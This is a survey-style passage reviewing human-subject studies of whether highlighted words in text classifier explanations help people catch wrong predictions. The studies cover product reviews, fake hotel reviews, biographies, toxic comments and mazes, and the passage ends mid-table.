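Readers often test a prediction by checking whether the highlighted words look like good reasons for it. In Chen, Liao and colleagues' sessions, people objected to highlights that marked a poor clue or missed a good one. This test works only if the reader knows which words are good clues. Some words that look like nonsense reliably separate two classes, while some that look like good reasons don't help the reader judge whether the label is right.

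### Why "problems" can predict a positive review

In Amazon product reviews, the word "problems" can be evidence that the customer was happy, because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, searched for words like this in five product categories. Their classifiers ignored word order, and the researchers removed very common words before training. Standard lists of such words include "no" and "not", so many of these phrases were probably reduced to "problems".

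In reviews of car products, "fit" usually signals a complaint, because buyers expect a part to fit and seldom praise it for that. "Minutes" predicts a positive review of a car product, where it tends to describe a quick installation, but a negative review of a pet product, where it tends to describe how soon the product broke.

Qu and colleagues found these words in three steps:

1. They trained a logistic regression classifier for each category on 200,000 reviews, half with one star and half with five, and took the 200 strongest words for each sentiment.
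2. They asked BART, a language model, how likely each word was to be positive in a review of that kind of product. They kept words that the classifier counted as positive but BART rated below 20%, words that the classifier counted as negative but BART rated above 80%, and words in between, which suggest neither sentiment.
3. They dropped any word whose removal did not significantly reduce the classifier's performance.

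The researchers had 300 people judge ten words each to check whether BART's ratings matched human intuition. Across 600 words, the correlation between people's judgements and BART's ratings was 0.91.

The third step excludes words that matter only because of a quirk in the training set. It would keep "Posting" in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier, because the held-out posts had the same message headers as the training posts. "Posting" and "problems" both look senseless and both improve accuracy on the test set. A reader can tell them apart only by knowing why each word goes with its class.

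### What people believed without an explanation

The same 300 people then each saw four of the unintuitive words, two that predicted positive reviews and two that predicted negative ones. They chose the sentiment they thought each word predicted and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. They also listed situations in which a reviewer might use the word that way.

Without help, fifty people chose the right sentiment for these words 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Every word was strong evidence, but they chose the right sentiment and also agreed that the evidence was strong in only 25% of cases. The words were picked for being unintuitive, so these figures don't show how well people understand ordinary highlights.

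The other five groups had tools that drew on the training reviews. One was a pie chart showing how many reviews containing the word were positive and how many were negative. Another listed 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word. The third showed common phrases for each sentiment. To find these phrases, a program started from the word and added up to five neighbouring words on each side until BART's confidence in the sentiment exceeded 80%. It then selected phrases that were frequent and different from one another.

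| Help | Right sentiment | Right sentiment, and accepted as strong evidence | Valid situations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | More often | More often | No clear change |
| Reviews | No clear change | More often | More often |
| Phrases | More often | No clear change (p = 0.056) | More often |
| Reviews and pie chart | More often | More often | No clear change |
| Phrases and pie chart | More often | More often | More often |

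The pie chart led people to the right answer but did not help them understand it. Those who saw it were no better than the unaided group at describing when a reviewer would use the word, and they did not find the system more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Qu and colleagues warn that people who see only numbers may believe a model is doing the right thing before they know why. No tool significantly raised people's confidence in their answers.

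Some participants worked out subtle reasons. One noted that the singular "star" is less likely to be positive than the plural in "five stars", and another noted that people aren't usually happy when something "just works".

Participants judged single words and never accepted or rejected a prediction, so the study doesn't show that better-explained highlights help anyone catch errors. The phrases do suggest how they could. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive and highlights "problems". A reader who knows that the word counts as positive because of "no problems" can check the words around it. If the review instead says "problems since the first week", the reader has reason to doubt the prediction.

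### Telling invented hotel reviews from real ones

A reader who finds a highlight senseless has much less other evidence to use when checking whether a hotel review is fake. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, studied this task with 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half came from TripAdvisor, and crowdworkers invented the other half without visiting the hotels. A linear support vector machine using word counts correctly classified 87% of held-out reviews.

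Each group of 80 crowdworkers practised on three reviews and then judged 20 more. The table shows how often they were right with different kinds of help.

| Help | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and two similar reviews, one real and one invented | 69.7% |
| Predicted label and highlights | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
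| Model alone | 87% |

Other groups saw highlights without a predicted label. The ten most heavily weighted words appeared in a single colour, so readers could not tell which class a word supported. These highlights improved accuracy only slightly. Lai and Tan suspect that even this gain came from the practice reviews, because one of the invented practice reviews had "my" highlighted many times. A participant described looking for the same pattern afterwards.

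Adding highlights to the predicted label had a much larger effect, about 11 percentage points, but that doesn't mean people used them to find the model's errors. People who saw both agreed with 78.7% of the predictions. Let a be the share of right predictions they accepted and b the share of wrong ones. With only two classes:

agreement: 0.87a + 0.13b = 0.787

accuracy: 0.87a + 0.13(1 − b) = 0.725

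Solving these gives a ≈ 79% and b ≈ 74%, so people accepted the model's errors (b) almost as often as its correct predictions (a). Lai and Tan found no significant difference between the two rates for this group. Most of the benefit of highlights therefore came from people following an accurate model more often.

Highlights on random words also increased agreement. People who saw them alongside the label followed the model 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the label but significantly less often than people who saw real highlights. Random highlights may have been hard to recognise in this task because the real ones also look arbitrary.

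People were also easily swayed by claims about the model's accuracy. Lai and Tan told some groups, falsely, that the model was right only 70%, 60% or 50% of the time. With two classes, 50% is no better than guessing, yet the group that heard this figure still followed the model more than people who heard no figure. When the researchers added that 50% meant "5 out of 10 times", agreement with the model fell by about ten percentage points and was no longer significantly different from that of people who heard no figure.

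### Teaching people why "Chicago" is suspicious

The word "Chicago" was one of the model's strongest signs of an invented review. People who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests are more likely to mention specific places. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried to teach people such patterns before asking them to judge reviews.

One tutorial was a list of guidelines based on earlier research. For example, invented reviews contain more superlatives and more words about things outside the hotel, such as "husband" and "vacation", while genuine ones have more concrete details about space, such as "small" and "bathroom". Other tutorials showed ten training reviews with highlights and correct labels.

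Sixteen engineering graduate students tried the tutorials while thinking aloud. All 12 who saw example reviews were confused about why the model linked particular words to one class, and they made up reasons to help them remember. Seven of the 12 memorised words or matched patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." Another developed a theory about length, reasoning that nobody would take the time to write more than five lines.

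The researchers then ran three experiments with 480 crowdworkers each. In the first, people who had taken a tutorial judged reviews without further help and were right about 60% of the time. They did better than people who had no tutorial, but the difference was significant only for the guidelines and for randomly chosen examples. Carefully selected examples were no better than random ones. Up to 90% of people found the combination of guidelines and examples useful, although it did not make them significantly more accurate than any other tutorial.

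In the second experiment, all participants took the combined tutorial and then received different kinds of help. Single-colour highlights made no significant difference to accuracy. Accuracy rose to about 70% when the highlights were red for words that suggested an invented review and green for words that suggested a genuine one. Adding the predicted label, the guidelines or a statement of the model's accuracy did not improve it significantly further.

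Two colours nearly reveal the label, which may explain why also showing the label added so little. A reader who sees mostly dark red words can usually infer that the model predicts "invented". People could reach 70% this way without understanding any of the words.

Lai and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that 26 of the 320 people with two-colour highlights beat the model on their 20 reviews, compared with two of 480 in the first experiment. But scores on only 20 reviews depend a lot on luck. If everyone were right 70% of the time and the model 86%, and people's mistakes were unrelated to the model's, about 7% of people would beat the model by chance, close to the 8% who did.

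The third experiment compared highlights from the support vector machine with highlights from BERT, a neural language model. BERT classified more accurately (90.9% against 86.3%), but people were more accurate with highlights from the support vector machine, the simpler model. For BERT, LIME's two-colour highlights helped people more than single-colour highlights based on attention weights. A tutorial improved people's accuracy with all three kinds of highlights.

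### The same labels with two kinds of highlights

In the hotel task, useful words looked arbitrary. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) studies the opposite situation, where highlights look sensible but the labels are often wrong. In the study, 600 people decided whether biographies from the BIOS dataset described professors or teachers.

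The researchers trained two logistic regression classifiers with no words in common. One used words that are more frequent in the biographies of professors or teachers than in those of people in other occupations, for both men and women, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other used the words that best predict a person's gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife".

They then chose 14 biographies on which both classifiers predicted the same label with similar, moderate probabilities. One group of participants saw LIME highlights from the first classifier, another saw highlights from the second, and a third saw only the labels. Any difference between the groups must therefore come from the highlights.

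| Person described | Predicted label | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, teacher | Teacher | 3 |
| Woman, professor | Teacher (wrong) | 3 |
| Woman, professor | Professor | 1 |
| Man, teacher | Professor (wrong) | 3 |
| Man, teacher | Teacher | 1 |
| Man, professor | Professor | 3 |

All six errors follow the stereotype that professors are men and teachers are women. The researchers included the two exceptions so that participants would not conclude that the model always relied on gender.

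After the task, people who had seen job-related highlights rated the model's fairness at 3.53 out of 5, compared with 2.54 for those who had seen gendered highlights. Yet both groups had received the same labels, with the same errors.

Average accuracy did not differ significantly: it was 59% without highlights, 57% with job-related highlights and 58% with gendered ones. But people rejected different labels depending on the highlights. According to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, the McCombs School of Business' summary of the study, the share of predictions people rejected was 4.5 percentage points higher when the highlights were gendered than when they were job-related. The next table compares each group with the one that saw no highlights.

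| Predictions rejected | Job-related highlights | Gendered highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, about men | Fewer (p = 0.011) | No clear change |
| Wrong, about women | No clear change | More, on weak evidence (p = 0.083) |
| Right, about men | Fewer, but a smaller drop | More, on weak evidence (p = 0.078) |
| Right, about women | More (p = 0.013) | No significant change (p = 0.110) |

With job-related highlights, people were less likely to notice that a man labelled "professor" was really a teacher, and they rejected more correct labels for women. With gendered highlights, they became more suspicious in general and rejected significantly more correct predictions across all the biographies than the group without highlights (p = 0.012). Neither kind of highlight improved the ratio of correct rejections to mistaken ones.

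The gendered highlights made errors more equal between men and women. Without highlights, participants mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers but only 21.9% of men professors, a difference of 19.3 points before rounding. With gendered highlights, the difference was 9.7 points, because participants made this mistake less often about women and more often about men. With job-related highlights, the difference was larger than with no highlights. Someone who cares about equal error rates might therefore prefer the gendered highlights, even though participants thought they were unfair and they did not help anyone find the model's mistakes.

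People who rated the model least fair had rejected 52% of its predictions, compared with 31% for those who rated it most fair. People who gave lower ratings made more good rejections and more bad ones. Since they rated the model after the task, disagreeing with it often could also have led them to judge it more harshly.

The experiment is limited because the researchers matched the labels, so the type of highlight could not indicate which labels were wrong. In ordinary use, a classifier that relies on pronouns may well make more errors than one that relies on "faculty", and suspicion would then be more useful. But a person checking a single prediction usually doesn't know whether the classifier makes more errors.

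### Ordinary words that carry gender

People who saw "she" or "husband" highlighted could easily guess that the model was using gender. The gendered classifier's vocabulary also included "dance", "art" and "engineering", which correlate strongly with gender in the biographies but don't look like signs of it. A reader who sees "dance" highlighted in support of "teacher" will probably think of a dance teacher and find the highlight reasonable.

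A word can favour one profession entirely through gender. In the BIOS data, women make up 60% of teachers and 45% of professors. Suppose a word occurs in 10% of women's biographies and 2% of men's, whatever their profession (both figures are invented). Its frequency in each profession is then:

teachers: 0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 2% = 6.8%

professors: 0.45 × 10% + 0.55 × 2% = 5.6%

Finding the word multiplies the odds that the person is a teacher rather than a professor by 6.8/5.6, or about 1.2. But once the reader knows from a pronoun that the person is a woman, the word adds no evidence, because women in the two professions use it equally often. A real word such as "dance" may also be more common among teachers of either gender, but its highlight would look the same whether or not it is.

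Hiding obviously gendered words is therefore not enough to keep gender out of a prediction. Schoeffer and colleagues cite De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding that classifiers misidentify women surgeons more often than men surgeons, and that such differences persist without pronouns and other explicit gender indicators. The contrastive explanations described earlier also showed that gender influenced the choice between professor and teacher. Someone who looks only for suspicious words among the highlights could easily miss this influence.

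### Random highlights and trust

If people can't tell good highlights from bad ones, their trust in a model might depend on highlights unrelated to how it works. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested this with classifiers that label tweets as offensive or not. People find that task much easier than spotting invented hotel reviews.

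The researchers used three classifiers, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. The worst was the same type of neural network as the best, but trained on reversed labels. Each classifier came in three versions, which highlighted the four words that mattered most to it, four random words, or no words. Participants labelled 15 tweets alone, then again with one of the nine versions. Of the 327 participants, 286 gave usable answers.

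To confirm that the real highlights reflected the classifiers' decisions, the researchers deleted all the other words and ran each classifier again. It gave the same label for at least 97% of the tweets. When they kept only the four random words instead, it gave the same label for 72% to 77%. The tweets averaged only 14 or 15 words, so the random highlights often included something relevant and made more sense than they might have in longer texts.

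The table shows average scores on a questionnaire about trust, where higher means more trust.

| Classifier's accuracy | Real highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that accuracy affects trust more than explanations do, and every version of a more accurate classifier did score higher on trust than every version of a less accurate one. But much of that difference comes from the classifier that was nearly always wrong, which nobody would use. Between the other two, 21 points of accuracy raised trust by only 0.1 when both showed real highlights, while replacing real highlights with random ones on the classifier with 76% accuracy lowered trust by 0.4. Highlights never raised average trust, and random ones lowered it most where the classifier made a noticeable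 number of mistakes.

People's behaviour differed from what they reported. The researchers counted how often someone who had labelled a tweet correctly switched to the classifier's wrong label. With the 97% classifier, this happened in 36% of possible cases with real highlights, 17% with random ones and 6% with none, although the group without highlights had reported the most trust. These percentages are uncertain because the classifier was so accurate that each person had only one chance to make the mistake, and each group had about 32 people. With the other two classifiers, the type of highlight made almost no difference to how often people switched.

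These results for tweets seem inconsistent with those for hotel reviews, where random highlights made people follow the model more. The difficulty of the task may explain the difference. Most people know which words make a tweet offensive, so they can tell that a highlight on a harmless word is odd, but they have no such standard for hotel reviews. The experiments also measured different things. Lai and Tan recorded agreement with the model, while the drop for tweets appeared in a questionnaire.

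*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a task without highlighted words. In the experiment, 218 people rated six job applicants from their CVs with the help of a system's suitability scores. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. People trusted the accurate scores more. Explanations hardly affected how closely people followed the accurate scores, but people who saw explanations followed the inaccurate scores more closely than people who didn't. The researchers had expected explanations to make the errors more obvious.

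### How much a sensible highlight should count

Sensible highlights are weaker evidence that a prediction is right if they often accompany wrong predictions too. In this invented example, a model is right 80% of the time, and three readers each judge whether its highlights make sense. The first knows which words separate the classes in this kind of text. The second relies on the everyday meanings of words, which don't help in this task. The third has mistaken ideas about the task.

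| Reader | Finds highlights sensible when the label is right | Finds highlights sensible when the label is wrong | Chance the label is right if they look sensible | Chance the label is right if they look senseless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the task | 90% | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| Goes by everyday meaning | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Has mistaken ideas | 50% | 70% | 74% | 87% |

The last two columns come from Bayes' rule. For the first reader, a sensible highlight gives:

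(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 90%

The second reader learns nothing from the highlights and would be wrong four times out of five if they rejected every prediction whose highlights look senseless. For the third reader, senseless-looking highlights are evidence that the prediction is correct. Even the first reader, who has good reason to doubt these predictions, would be wrong 40% of the time if they rejected them all.

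A word's plausibility is therefore evidence about the label only if the reader understands the task correctly. That includes knowing why a word goes with a class, because the reason determines where the pattern stops holding. Lai and colleagues point out that "Chicago" would mean something else in reviews of New York hotels, where a guest might mention it as a comparison. A reader who had only memorised that the word signals a deceptive review would make the same mistake as the model.

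## Which wrong predictions people catch

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone accept or reject a prediction only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Suppose a system answers "Ulm" when asked where Albert Einstein was born, and highlights the sentence about his birth in a trusted source. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. But suppose a classifier labels a film review positive and highlights the opening, which praises the special effects. The reviewer then complains about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. The highlighted words are positive, but the sentiment depends on the whole review, so the reader has to read all of it to check the label.

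Fok and Weld compare verifiable explanations to problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Finding a way out of a maze can take a long time, but anyone can quickly follow a marked path and see whether it crosses a wall. To check which of three exits is nearest, though, the reader needs the shortest path to each. Highlights that support the label "professor" are often insufficient in the same way, because they don't show how well "teacher" would fit.

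Even an explanation that exposes every error may leave the reader to find the right answer. Fok and Weld imagine a task with 1,000 classes and a model that is right 10% of the time, with explanations that let people recognise every error. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would then score:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

Someone who is right 50% of the time alone would score only 55%, despite also catching every error.

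Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tasks from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and the model together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw only predictions and confidence values. This pattern fits the theory, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. The five tasks they judged to allow it were trivia, questions about Wikipedia articles, mazes and two sets of multiple-choice questions, and none involved classifying a text.

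They also object to judging reliance on a model by the outcome alone. If a person is right 60% of the time and a model 99.999% of the time, accepting the model's answer is sensible even on the rare occasions it is wrong. The experiments below count every accepted error as overreliance, even when accepting it was reasonable given what the person knew.

### Fourteen biographies that a model got wrong

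In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) tested whether highlights help more with some errors than with others. They used a logistic regression classifier that classified 89% of its test biographies correctly, and the same five professions as Liu and colleagues. LIME highlighted the words that counted most for and against each prediction.

The researchers picked 30 biographies that the classifier had got wrong, and 12 volunteers labelled them without help. The researchers dropped 11 because the volunteers' most common answer matched the classifier's, then chose 14 of the other 19 to cover a range of difficulty.

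They measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no help:

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here a is the share of people who chose the most common answer, which is at least 0.2 with five professions. The score d is 0 if everyone gives the same answer, 0.5 if 60% choose the most common answer, and 1 if the answers are spread evenly. It does not depend on which answer is right, so a biography that everyone mislabels in the same way counts as easy.

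These are five of the 14 biographies:

| Content of the biography | True profession | Prediction | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an education degree and began teaching at an elementary school | Teacher | Professor | 0.06 |
| Has clinical interests in neurosurgery and reconstructive surgery | Surgeon | Physician | 0.17 |
| Tells patients about their medical and surgical options | Physician | Surgeon | 0.37 |
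| Studied psychology and was a professor at Harvard for ten years | Psychologist | Professor | 0.55 |
| Founded a centre that helps children with learning difficulties | Teacher | Psychologist | 0.61 |

The main experiment had 200 participants, all with at least an undergraduate degree. Each person first labelled nine of the 14 biographies, chosen at random, without seeing the classifier's predictions. The final difficulty scores came from these answers. Each person then judged the other five biographies, shown with the classifier's wrong predictions and mixed in with 14 that it had classified correctly. For this part, 97 people saw predictions with highlights and 103 saw predictions only. Nobody received feedback or learned how accurate the classifier was.

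The next table shows how often an average participant gave the same wrong answer as the classifier. The percentages come from converting the published regression coefficients.

| Difficulty | No help | Prediction only | Prediction and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (below 0.25) | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium (0.25 to 0.5) | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard (above 0.5) | 52% | 74% | 77% |

On easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong predictions than people who saw only the predictions. This benefit shrank as difficulty increased and disappeared on hard biographies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people can check the highlights only if they already know the answer.

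Wrong predictions cut people's accuracy on easy biographies from 93% without help to 78%, or to 86% when the predictions came with highlights. The researchers had expected the classifier to make little difference on these biographies, because people could label them without help. At every level of difficulty, people who saw wrong predictions, with or without highlights, gave the same wrong answers significantly more often than people who had no help.

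### How firm the result is

The effect of highlights on agreement changed significantly with difficulty (p = 0.039), but their effect on accuracy did not (p = 0.118). When Zhang and colleagues compared the two groups at each level of difficulty, none of the differences in agreement was significant, not even the drop from 21% to 13% on easy biographies (p = 0.141).

The easy and hard levels contain only three biographies each, so one unusual text could change either result. The 12 volunteers had mostly disagreed with the classifier on the hard biographies, but 52% of the larger group's answers matched its wrong predictions even without its help. Much of the later agreement on these texts may therefore not be overreliance.

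Some of the labels are also debatable, because BIOS takes them from an opening line that participants never saw. A careful reader could accept the prediction "professor" for someone who held that job at Harvard for ten years, even if the label is different.

Zhang and colleagues did not analyse the 14 correct predictions, which they included only to make the classifier seem reasonably accurate. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who saw highlights also rejected more correct predictions.

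### Reviews and law-school questions

A larger experiment also found that highlights helped people catch errors in one task but not in others. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for three tasks and analysed about 100 people per group. They chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people working alone. This left room for people and the model together to do better than either alone, and nobody could reach the best score just by following the model.

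| Task | Questions per person | Model alone | People alone, in a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of beer reviews | 50 | 84% | 87% |
| Sentiment of book reviews | 50 | 84% | 85% |
| Law School Admission Test (LSAT) | 20 | 65% | 67% |

For the reviews, LIME highlighted words that had influenced a RoBERTa model. For the LSAT questions, which test logical reasoning, the researchers wrote a short argument for each answer, including the wrong ones. One group saw only the model's predictions and confidence, and other groups also saw explanations. Participants learned after each question whether they had been right.

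In all three tasks, people helped by the model did better than people or the model alone, but explanations did not significantly increase the gain. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time without help, 89% with predictions and confidence values, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the predicted class.

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. But on book reviews, people's accuracy on the model's errors rose by 5%.

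Bansal and colleagues suggest this happened because the model's errors on book reviews were mostly on texts people found easy. Participants got feedback after each review, so they could quickly learn not to rely on the model. In a sample of written comments, 30% of people in the book task said they mostly ignored the model, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for LSAT questions. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that highlights help with easy cases, but the feedback may have mattered as much as the highlights. Few studies allow a comparison. The 2025 meta-analysis *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* includes only ten studies that gave people feedback during the main task, and three of the 14 tasks in those studies come from Bansal and colleagues.

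People rarely used explanations to look for errors. Of the people in the sample who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% described using them to check the model's reasoning. Another 9% used them to read faster. When one of the researchers chose convincing phrases to highlight by hand, more people found the explanations useful than with LIME (53% against 38% for beer reviews), but people were not significantly more accurate.

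The confidence values were already a good guide to where the errors were. In both sets of reviews, seven of the model's eight errors were among the 25 predictions with the lowest confidence. Someone who accepted the other 25 and judged these 25 alone, with 82% accuracy, would be right on:

(24 + 0.82 × 25) / 50 = 89%

This matches the result for people who saw predictions and confidence values on beer reviews, although people may find the low-confidence reviews harder than average. The remaining errors are the kind that a confidence value makes harder to notice.

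Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining both possible answers when the classifier's confidence was low. In a mixed review, for example, they highlighted both the positive and the negative words. People then agreed less often with low-confidence predictions, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

### Toxic comments with and without highlights

In some tasks, highlights mark evidence for only one of the classes, so they are more useful for checking some errors than others. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) studied a neural network that highlighted toxic passages in comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. When the network predicted that a comment was harmless, it usually highlighted little or nothing.

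The correct answers came from separate crowdworkers, 54 of whom rated each comment as toxic or not. The 480 participants in the main experiment predicted what share of a comment's raters had called it toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. The researchers included many of the network's errors so that participants would have plenty to correct. They chose comments intending the network to be right on half of them, based on older labels from about ten people per comment, but by the new labels it was right on only 37.5%.

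| Help | Correct | Agreed with model | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments judged toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights only | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Seeing the network's predictions made people agree with it about ten percentage points more often but did not make them more accurate. Adding highlights did not significantly change agreement or accuracy, but it saved time (p = 0.032).

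The highlights had a clearer effect on people who saw no predictions. With highlights, they wrongly judged fewer harmless comments to be toxic (p = 0.034) but missed more toxic ones (p = 0.004). A highlighted phrase gives readers something specific to assess, and they may decide that it isn't offensive. If the network has missed an insult, no highlight draws attention to it. Carton and colleagues think people neglected the unhighlighted text, but they inferred this from the errors and did not record where anyone looked.

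Two other kinds of highlights gave similar results. One marked only the most toxic passage, and the other marked individual words from a simple bag-of-words model, whether or not they fitted the network's prediction.

This task was hard in Zhang and colleagues' sense, because people were right only about half the time without help. A reader may recognise an insult but not know whether 40% or 60% of strangers would call it toxic, and highlighting the insult doesn't show which. The high error rate may also have made participants more suspicious than they would be of an ordinary classifier.

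### Errors that go unnoticed

People miss more errors on difficult texts, so they can also misjudge how accurate a classifier is. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022) showed participants sentences from shoppers' descriptions of a laptop or a jacket they wanted to buy. Each sentence had a label, and participants said whether the label was correct. They saw no highlights and did not know who or what had chosen the labels.

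The researchers sorted the sentences by how many people in an earlier group had classified them correctly. Everyone had classified the easy sentences correctly, for instance because the writer asked for pockets and a hood. For the difficult sentences, 70% to 80% of people had been right. For the impossible sentences, such as one about buying a cheap new one, 40% to 60% had been right.

Three groups of 45 people saw the same 30 sentences, of which ten were easy, ten difficult and ten impossible. All the labels were invented, and in each group 22 of the 30 (73%) were right. The eight wrong labels were all on easy sentences for one group, on difficult sentences for another, and on impossible sentences for the third. Participants then estimated how many labels had been right.

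| Sentences with the mistakes | Estimated accuracy | Agreement on those ten sentences | Mistakes accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66% | 21% | 1% |
| Difficult | 73% | 58% | 48% |
| Impossible | 78% | 67% | 59% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. Only two of the ten labels were right, so even if people always agreed with those two, the rest of their agreement must have been with wrong labels. For the impossible sentences, this means people accepted at least (6.7 − 2) / 8 = 59% of the wrong labels. Several participants wrote that they had accepted a label when either answer seemed possible.

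Difficult sentences also made people doubt correct labels. Two more groups saw only correct labels. The group that saw only easy sentences estimated the accuracy at 95%, but the group that saw the same mixture of sentences as the other groups estimated it at 82%. For the labels with eight mistakes on impossible sentences, the estimate was 78%, only four points lower, although the true accuracy was 27 points lower, at 73%.

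Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes come to mind more easily when people estimate accuracy. People could therefore trust a classifier too much if it mostly fails on ambiguous texts. If they then check its predictions less carefully, they may also miss errors they would otherwise have recognised.

### Effort and knowledge

Zhang and colleagues attribute missed errors to what people know, while Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) attribute them to the effort of checking. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they argue that people weigh the effort and reward of three options: accepting the prediction, doing the task themselves, or using the explanation to check. If checking takes about as much work as the task itself, an explanation gives people little reason to check. If the task is laborious and the explanation makes checking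 quick, people should accept fewer wrong predictions.

They tested this on 731 people who had to pick the correct one of a maze's four exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time in most experiments. Its explanation was the path to that exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

| Change | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of no path, small or medium maze | No clear change |
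| Highlighted path instead of no path, large maze | Lower |
| Written directions instead of a highlighted path | Higher |
| Path turns blue after crossing a wall | Average of 0%, among 15 people |
| 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct answer | Lower |

The written directions contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to trace them through the maze step by step. These directions were no better than no explanation. In another experiment, people gave up more of their pay to get explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to use.

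Explanations helped with hard mazes, whereas with biographies they helped on the easy ones, because the two tasks were hard for different reasons. A large maze takes longer, but it has a definite answer, and a path through a wall is plainly wrong. Zhang and colleagues' hard biographies took no more work to read than the easy ones, but several professions seemed possible, and highlighting "research" does not rule any of them out. Vasconcelos and colleagues say their results may not apply to tasks without a clear answer, or to highlights that show only which words influenced a prediction.

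A simple inequality combines the two accounts. Let q be the chance that a prediction is wrong, r the chance that checking would lead the person to the right answer if it is wrong, B the value of a right answer and c the cost of the effort. Leaving aside right predictions that people reject by mistake, checking is worthwhile if:

q · r · B > c

Suppose q is 20% and a right answer earns 50 cents (B). If the person would recognise and correct 90% of errors (r), checking earns them 9 cents on average. If they would correct only 10%, it earns them 1 cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues changed the reward B and the effort c, while Zhang and colleagues used texts with very different values of r. A larger reward can make people check more, but it won't help much if they can't identify the right answer.

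For text classification, people's knowledge seems to explain more of the pattern than effort does. In Bansal and colleagues' study, beer and book reviews each took about 17 seconds to judge, yet highlights had opposite effects on how often people caught the model's errors in the two tasks. This would make sense if the errors were more obvious in one task, but it is hard to explain by a difference in effort. Similarly, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake had little idea of the answer, and highlights led them to accept right and wrong predictions almost equally often.

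People sometimes accept a wrong prediction even when they could have answered correctly themselves. On the easy biographies, people working alone gave the classifier's wrong answer only 4% of the time, but people who saw its prediction accepted it 21% of the time. Most of them could presumably have named the right profession. Either they didn't think a bonus of one penny per correct answer was worth careful reading, or the prediction made them doubt the answer they would otherwise have given. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

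Sun similarly divides remedies for overreliance into those that make people consider the evidence for themselves and those that explain the system so that people can tell when it is reliable. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that tested ways to make people think, such as a waiting period before the explanation appeared. People accepted fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer right ones.

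Showing confidence values may help more than giving a longer explanation. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of high-stakes decisions, showing the system's confidence significantly improved how well people's reliance matched the system's correctness, while written explanations had little effect. The study did not test word highlights.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends that developers first test a group without explanations, then choose the explanations that add the most to what those people already know. For the biographies that people find hard, developers might show how the professions differ instead of adding more highlights.

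## Checking the model as a whole: predicting, editing and choosing classifiers

Someone deciding whether to use a classifier needs to know how it will behave on new texts. Seeing predictions with explanations might teach people this, even if the explanations don't help much in checking any single label. To test this, researchers have asked people to predict a classifier's output, edit texts to change the output, choose the better of two classifiers, and correct the words that a classifier relies on.

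### Guessing the output from highlighted words

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) showed crowdworkers texts with 10 or 20 highlighted words and asked them to guess the label a neural network had given, whether or not that label was right. One network labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and another assigned newsgroup posts to Christianity or atheism.

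| Highlights | Correct guesses, film reviews | Correct guesses, newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
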